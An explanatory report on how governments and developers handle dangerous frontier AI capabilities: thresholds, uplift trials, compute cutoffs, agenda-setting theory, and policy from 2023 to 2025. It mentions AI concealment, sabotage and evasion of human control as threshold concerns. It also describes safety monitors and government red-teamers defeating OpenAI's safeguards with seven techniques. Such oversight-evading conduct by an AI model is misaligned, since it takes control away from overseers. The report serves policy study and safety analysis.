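# How governments respond to dangerous capabilities in frontier AI, and what draws political attention to them

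## What capability thresholds are and how an issue reaches governments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. Some of the same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Since 2023 the companies have tried to set capability thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a government says stronger safeguards must apply.

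Most thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie thresholds to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core of these policies as if-then commitments, in which a developer names in advance the steps it will take if a model reaches a stated level. It might guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) or block certain requests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

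The frameworks began as voluntary documents. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, they later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### The main dangers and how developers define them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

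OpenAI also uses two levels, which it explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

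Loss of human control is harder to define as a level of skill, so Anthropic's threshold also considers a system's circumstances. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and concealment to make sabotage with lasting global consequences plausible. Automated AI research could speed up progress enough to bring on all the other dangers quickly. Anthropic would consider the threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI-driven research doubled the pace of AI progress.

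The companies define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording on cyberattack and found that Anthropic had dropped the category in February 2026, that OpenAI bases its threshold on what the model can do, and that Google DeepMind bases its own on how much additional harm to expect. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold but stay below Google DeepMind's. The scale of harm also varies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down for not explicitly linking its thresholds to those figures.

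### How anyone decides that a model has crossed

Developers do most of the testing. They run automated question sets and simulated tasks, ask specialists to find the limits of what the model can do, and sometimes run trials with human volunteers. Outside evaluators such as METR may repeat or extend this work, as may two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold meant to be triggered before a model reaches the dangerous level. An alert leads to closer analysis, with outside experts where needed, and then to a decision about safeguards. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

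A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because better prompting or tools might have drawn the ability out. Developers have therefore acted when they could not rule a danger out, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did with biology safeguards in 2025. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model named Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from newer flaws and had experts direct the model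 against a hardened browser and operating system. Crossing a threshold changes the conditions of release but need not prevent it, and OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold has become harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which tests will settle the question.

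Governments can usually observe only a company's announcement, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the underlying claim is hard for anyone else to check because the tests are internal and proprietary. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) add in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as has happened in climate negotiations.

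### Uplift

Many thresholds are based on uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools already available. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at some task using only the internet, and 25% succeed when they also have the model. The ratio is 2.5 and the difference is 15 percentage points. Both numbers matter, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.25% has the same ratio but a difference of only 0.15 points. The harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does, and Anterola and colleagues multiply these quantities together to get expected harm. If 40 people a year attempted the task in the first example, expected successes would rise from four to ten a year.

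*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare a new model with earlier AI models instead of with no AI, because each step then looks small and the total can grow without anyone objecting. It also faults company thresholds for not specifying whether the user is a novice or an expert. The term "uplift" has more than one meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, which differs from the improvement in a person's chances of success.

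Small trials can easily miss a real effect. With 20 people in each group of the invented example, the expected result is two successes against five. Even if the model were useless, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in its favour about one time in five, so the result would not be proof. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual standard, the experimenters would need roughly 100 people in each group. Effects are even harder to detect when successes are rare. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 novices but expected far more successes than the 5 to 7% they observed, which left them about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A finding of "no significant difference" in such a trial is weak evidence of safety. The comparison is also less reliable if the control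 group uses AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for these tests, warns that people in that group may encounter AI through ordinary search engines or use it at home.

### Training compute as a legal stand-in

Lawmakers needed a rule that did not depend on such contestable tests, so they chose training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step, and a compute threshold is a legal cutoff set in FLOP. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the two best-known cases. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

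There were good reasons to base thresholds on training compute. More of it has predictably made models better at their basic task of predicting text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that officials can detect and count compute, and that a few chip manufacturers control the supply. A developer can also calculate the amount before training begins, when there is no model to test.

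But the link between compute and danger weakens over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about seven months to two years. Developers can also spend compute after training, when the model is being used (inference), by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that matches one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, and finds that no existing legal threshold attaches any duty to inference. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or adapt a finished model, typically with under 1% of the original compute according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

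A compute threshold can still be useful. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve proper testing, which seems the most defensible use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests keeping the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and adding a lower one for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. OpenAI now has a legal-compliance policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that depends on compute thresholds, alongside its own Preparedness Framework, which does not.

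### Why officials take up some dangers and not others

A test result inside a company does not automatically become an issue in parliament. Political scientists have spent half a century studying how problems get onto the political agenda, mostly using American cases, and their theories differ on how this happens for a danger that experts forecast but that has not yet hurt anyone.

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three more or less separate streams: the problems officials recognise, the proposals specialists keep ready, and politics, meaning elections, changes of government and the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and waiting advocates push their proposal through. Officials are less likely to recognise a forecast danger as a problem, because they can dispute a test score more easily than a flood.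 Kingdon's account implies that governments will act on such a danger only when something else opens the window, perhaps a new administration or an accident in a neighbouring field, and that they will adopt a measure somebody drafted earlier.

Thomas Birkland put more weight on the accident itself. In *After Disaster* (1997), he studied focusing events, which are sudden, rare events that do visible harm and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law within a year and a half, though it had failed to agree on one for more than a decade. On this view, only specialists pay attention to a danger until it causes a disaster. But Birkland's definition also includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later, so a near miss or an attack that caused little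 damage might qualify. It is doubtful whether a company's warning about its own model would count.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), studied longer periods and found that policy stayed stable for years and then changed abruptly. Their main example was civilian nuclear power, which a small circle of officials and firms ran under a favourable public image until critics changed that image and took the issue to other institutions. On this account, a forecast danger should have little effect on policy while the evidence builds up, and then lead to a change out of proportion to the event that triggers it. The signs of such a change are a new description of the issue, such as a shift from economic competition to public safety, and its arrival at a new committee, court or state legislature, but the theory can't be used to predict when the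 change will happen.

Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about what follows the alarm. His 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology" described an issue-attention cycle. Experts first worry about a problem the public has not noticed, and then some event brings public alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. Interest fades after people learn what a solution would cost. The issue then settles at a low level of attention, though offices and programmes founded during the excitement often survive. A danger that is only forecast belongs to the first stage. If a scare brings it to public attention, Downs would expect governments to have limited time to act before interest fades, and it should fade faster without actual victims.

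Research on agenda-setting by the press began with Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters ranked as important very closely matched those the news had emphasised. The effect is on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, rather than on their opinions about it. A forecast danger can get into the news without casualties, through a resignation, a leaked document or a frightening product launch, so this account gives such dangers a better chance of political attention than other accounts do. However, reporters also cover what politicians are already discussing, so a match between coverage and official concern does not show which came first.

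These theories are easy to fit to events in hindsight, because anyone can find a policy window once a law has passed. Testing them requires dates and a record of the warnings and incidents that led to nothing.

Government planning rules can also exclude dangers that have been forecast. Mengesha and colleagues note that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. They argue that a government without an explicit, recurring planning process is likely to react to whichever risk is salient at the moment.

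### Attention and action

Political attention consists of speeches, hearings and news, while action changes what a developer must do, or at least what it has promised to do. An issue can get a lot of attention for years without any law being passed, and a legislature can pass a technical measure that hardly anyone outside it notices. A scale of six response levels separates attention from action.

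| Level | Government response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Most national governments before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| 1 | Statements and hearings | A US Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023 |
| 2 | Voluntary testing or pledges | In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk |
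| 3 | Mandatory disclosure | California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework |
| 4 | Mandatory outside testing | Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model, using independent experts if it wishes, and fine a provider that refuses access |
| 5 | Power to delay or block a model | Article 93 of the same Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that does not comply |

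Binding action starts at level 3. A bill counts only as attention until it becomes law, so a proposal to ban a whole class of models is at level 1, the same as an ordinary hearing. The levels record what a government may do, not how well or how often it does it. A regulator can hold a level 5 power and never use it, and a level 2 testing agreement with a capable institute may reveal more real problems than a disclosure law that companies satisfy with boilerplate.

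## 2023 and 2024: the first government responses to frontier AI

### How the issue reached Congress

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, and official tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, but no major developer paused.

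On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. According to the official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman suggested that the government might license and test models "above a threshold of capabilities". Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define that threshold. Altman replied that training compute would be the easiest measure but capabilities would be more accurate. He gave two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and a model that could help create novel biological agents. Marcus wanted a new Cabinet-level agency and testing of models by independent scientists before release. Montgomery opposed regulating the technology itself and asked for rules on particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest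 uses.

Much of the questioning was about elections, jobs, privacy, copyright and children. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Two weeks later, AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that explicitly mentioned extinction, saying that reducing the risk of it from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign.

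No disaster had prompted any of this. Marcus told the senators about one chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and another that seemed to have played a part in a suicide. These were serious harms to individuals, but they did not involve weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and no senator gave them as the reason for the hearing.

The senators gave other reasons for the hearing. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said they could not have held it a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal opened with a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He and others said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators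 to regulate them. The hearing most likely happened because officials could try ChatGPT for themselves, already regretted their handling of social media, and were being asked for rules by the people building AI. The extinction statement cannot have caused the hearing, because it came afterwards. The pause letter may have contributed.

Interest in Congress had also been growing before ChatGPT. The *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, counted more than three times as many mentions of AI in the congressional record for 2019 and 2020 as for the two years before. ChatGPT sped up this trend. Its effect fits better with the research on news coverage and salience than with Birkland's work on focusing events, because ChatGPT did no sudden and visible harm.

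The share of local US elected officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, to 74% in May and June 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues. They surveyed 524 officials in the first round and 504 in the second, from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Agreement rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

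The overall rise is more certain than the narrowing of the gap. In the regression, which used average scores on a five-point scale and corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between the two parties' shifts was not statistically significant. The two waves also had different respondents. The second wave took place in the same weeks as Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, so the survey cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of warnings about AI.

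The officials' answers about particular effects of AI, such as surveillance or job losses, barely changed, and their support for particular policies also stayed about the same. But the share expecting AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They had come to want regulation but had not settled on what it should contain, so its content was left to people who already had proposals.

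According to Hatz and colleagues, members of Congress introduced 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191, an increase of 440%, and 14 of those became law, mostly on narrow subjects such as deepfakes in political advertising. Congress passed no comprehensive law, so its response to frontier risk stayed at level 1.

### Company pledges and Executive Order 14110

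President Biden's administration began by securing pledges from AI companies. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have insiders and outside experts test their models before release, including for biological and cyber misuse, and to protect their model weights. Fifteen companies had made such pledges by the end of October, according to a White House fact sheet republished by NCOIL (2023), an association of state insurance legislators. The pledges were at level 2, and the White House could not enforce them.

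On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These closely match the dangers in company safety frameworks. The definition was based on a model's underlying capabilities, so a model met it even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

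The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. They had to report:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

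Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies were to include any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

The order set temporary compute thresholds to determine which models it covered. The general threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, it was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. These models need far less compute than chatbots, and the general threshold would have missed them. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of 10<sup>26</sup>, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

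Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At that theoretical maximum, a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 11 to 12 days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training runs are slower, but the reporting rule gave officials some idea of who could build a covered model.

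The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) notes that President Trump had used the same law during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of critical supplies. Biden could use it without a vote in Congress. But the order required companies only to report. They did not have to run any particular test, wait for approval or obtain the kind of licence Altman had proposed, and no official could stop a release.

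The Commerce Department used the power. In January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had compelled developers to hand over safety test results and other information. The department moved more slowly towards a permanent system. It ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a regular reporting rule that September, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The department had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

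The reporting duty, a level 3 response, came eleven months after the launch of ChatGPT, and no incident prompted it. That counts against the view that governments bind companies only after a disaster. Such a duty may also depend little on broad agreement, since one president created this one by executive order and the next revoked it the same way.

### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

Two days after Biden signed the order, Rishi Sunak's government in Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The declaration recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It created no duties and was at level 1, but it showed that governments with very different political systems would sign the same description of the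 problem.

Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak's government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did so in the week before the meeting. Anthropic had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was level 2 because a company could refuse.

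The UK and the United States each set up an institute to test frontier models. The UK turned a taskforce it had set up earlier that year, with an initial £100 million, into the AI Safety Institute, now called AISI. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, during the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The American institute depended on agreements with the companies, and in August 2024 it signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. In October 2024, Biden followed his executive order with a national security memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which made the institute the main government contact for voluntary testing.

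The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, dealt directly with capability thresholds. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

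On paper, the Seoul commitments went further than Biden's order, because the companies accepted that they might have to give up a model. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and no government could penalise a company for breaking its commitments. Seoul therefore also rates level 2. The commitments spread safety frameworks well beyond the three companies that had started writing them, although not all of the later frameworks set capability thresholds.

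### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to turn promises of this kind into law. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and models whose developers could reasonably expect similar performance. The state senate passed the bill on May 21, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). Legislators then narrowed the bill's scope by adding a cost test.

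A late version of the bill, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the cost thresholds, so the law would stop covering a model that became cheap enough to train, however dangerous it was.

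The bill targeted "critical harms", meaning mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion worked as a rough uplift test, because a developer would be responsible only for what its model added.

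Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check its compliance every year. The developer had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported dangers. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

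Under the bill, the attorney general could sue violators and ask a court for an injunction, which might have kept a model off the market. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, that is $10 million and $30 million. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations. The bill rates level 1 because it did not become law. If it had, its audits would have gone beyond level 3, and its ban on unreasonably risky releases would have brought California to level 5, through the courts rather than a regulator.

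Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and so did Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI. Anthropic moved to cautious support after the bill was amended in August. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules on frontier safety, fifteen months after its chief executive had suggested licensing to the Senate. The dispute did not follow party lines. The bill's legislative sponsors were all Democrats, but Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it.

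The State Assembly passed the bill by a wide margin on August 28, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even "the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that any solution should be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed, however, that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought that a California-only law might be justified.

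There were good arguments for the veto. Training compute was already becoming a poorer guide to danger, for the reasons given earlier, and the $100 million test would have excluded the cheap but capable models that worried Newsom. Evidence of danger was also thin in September 2024, when no leading developer had announced that a model had crossed its main threshold for biological weapons. Developers would have had to guess what a court would later consider an unreasonable risk, in a field without settled tests or experienced auditors. The problem was worst for companies that publish their model weights, since they would have remained partly responsible for versions that other people modified cheaply. CalChamber (2024), the state Chamber of Commerce, argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened California's position as the centre of the industry.

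In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters answered some of these objections. They pointed out that it applied to a handful of companies spending more than $100 million on a model, and that most startups would have few or no new duties. Many leading developers were already running tests like those the bill required, under their promises to the White House. A company could still publish a model's weights if it tested the model first and reasonably judged it safe.

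Newsom's point about small models supports a broader law or a better threshold more than it supports having no law. His point about the setting in which a model is used is weaker for the dangers the bill addressed, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window, and its developer may not know who is using it or why. The objection about evidence was stronger in 2024 than it would be a year later, but accepting it would mean that a legislature had to wait for proof that only the developers can produce.

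On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading researchers to help the state design safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener replied in a post on X that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Biden's reporting requirement was still in force, but it placed no restrictions on companies and would end in less than four months.

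## 2025: models reach biology thresholds as US policy turns to competition

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for American dominance in AI and an action plan to achieve it. In May, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its newest model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar position on one of its products in July.

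| 2025 | Model capability | Federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| January 20–23 | | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 and orders an action plan |
| February | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet and warns that later models may need stronger safeguards | Vice President Vance speaks at the Paris summit |
| May 22 | Anthropic applies its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
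| June 3 | | The Commerce Department turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI |
| July 1 | | The Senate removes the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 |
| July 17 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | |
| July 23 | | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| August 7 | OpenAI treats the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology | |
| December 11 | | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |

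### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, the set of safeguards that Anthropic's policy then required at the lower of its weapons thresholds. Anthropic explained that it had to apply these stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial described in Anthropic's technical report on the Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% (±13 points), compared with 63% (±13) for the group using Claude Opus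 4 and 42% (±11) for the group using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The uplift, measured as a ratio to the control group's score, was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's analysis found that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a difference of 80 points, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule the danger out. The small size of the groups supports that caution, since the ratio could be as low as about 1.3 or as high as about 6.3 if the two averages were really at opposite ends of their ranges.

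Another weakness was that the trial could clear Opus 4 or leave the question open, but could not have put the model over the upper line. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points. The trial also graded written plans, which is some way from testing success in a laboratory, and every participant made at least one critical error.

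Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score above 80% counted as evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

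Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 was based only partly on test results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next most advanced model would get these safeguards even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to practise applying them before they were required. It also reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

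The safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Separate AI models screened users' prompts and Claude's responses, and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around the screening and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access and limits on outgoing data that made such large files slower to copy. Anthropic built these defences mainly against capable criminals and other non-state groups.

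### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated a model as having High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the product met this threshold. It applied the safeguards for High capability anyway, because its earlier models had been close to the threshold and a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any one of them looking important.

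SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, provided some of the evidence. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On other tests the agent did no better than o3. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its knowledge as close to a specialist's but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks, and noticed wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

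OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, mostly contractors trained in sciences other than biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes about making a biological weapon or toxin, one with only search engines and one with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on the toxin quiz was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the quiz about a bacterial agent, the average was 37.8% without ChatGPT agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect and found none.

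That result is weaker evidence about the model than it looks. The participants used a version with safeguards, so the trial measured how much help the safeguards let through. Anthropic had tested a model without safeguards, so the two sets of numbers cannot be compared. An hour is also short compared with the weeks or months of repeated use that OpenAI expected a real attacker to need.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions on dangerous biology. One automated monitor picked out conversations about biology, and a second checked whether an answer was safe to show. The second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set of examples, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI could also ban users or report them to the police.

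Before release, OpenAI gave government testers at CAISI and AISI access to prototypes so that they could attack the safeguards. Over four rounds, AISI found seven techniques that reliably defeated the safeguards, and OpenAI patched all seven, although the arrangement was voluntary (level 2).

Three weeks later, OpenAI also treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High. By August, then, the classification covered the company's main product.

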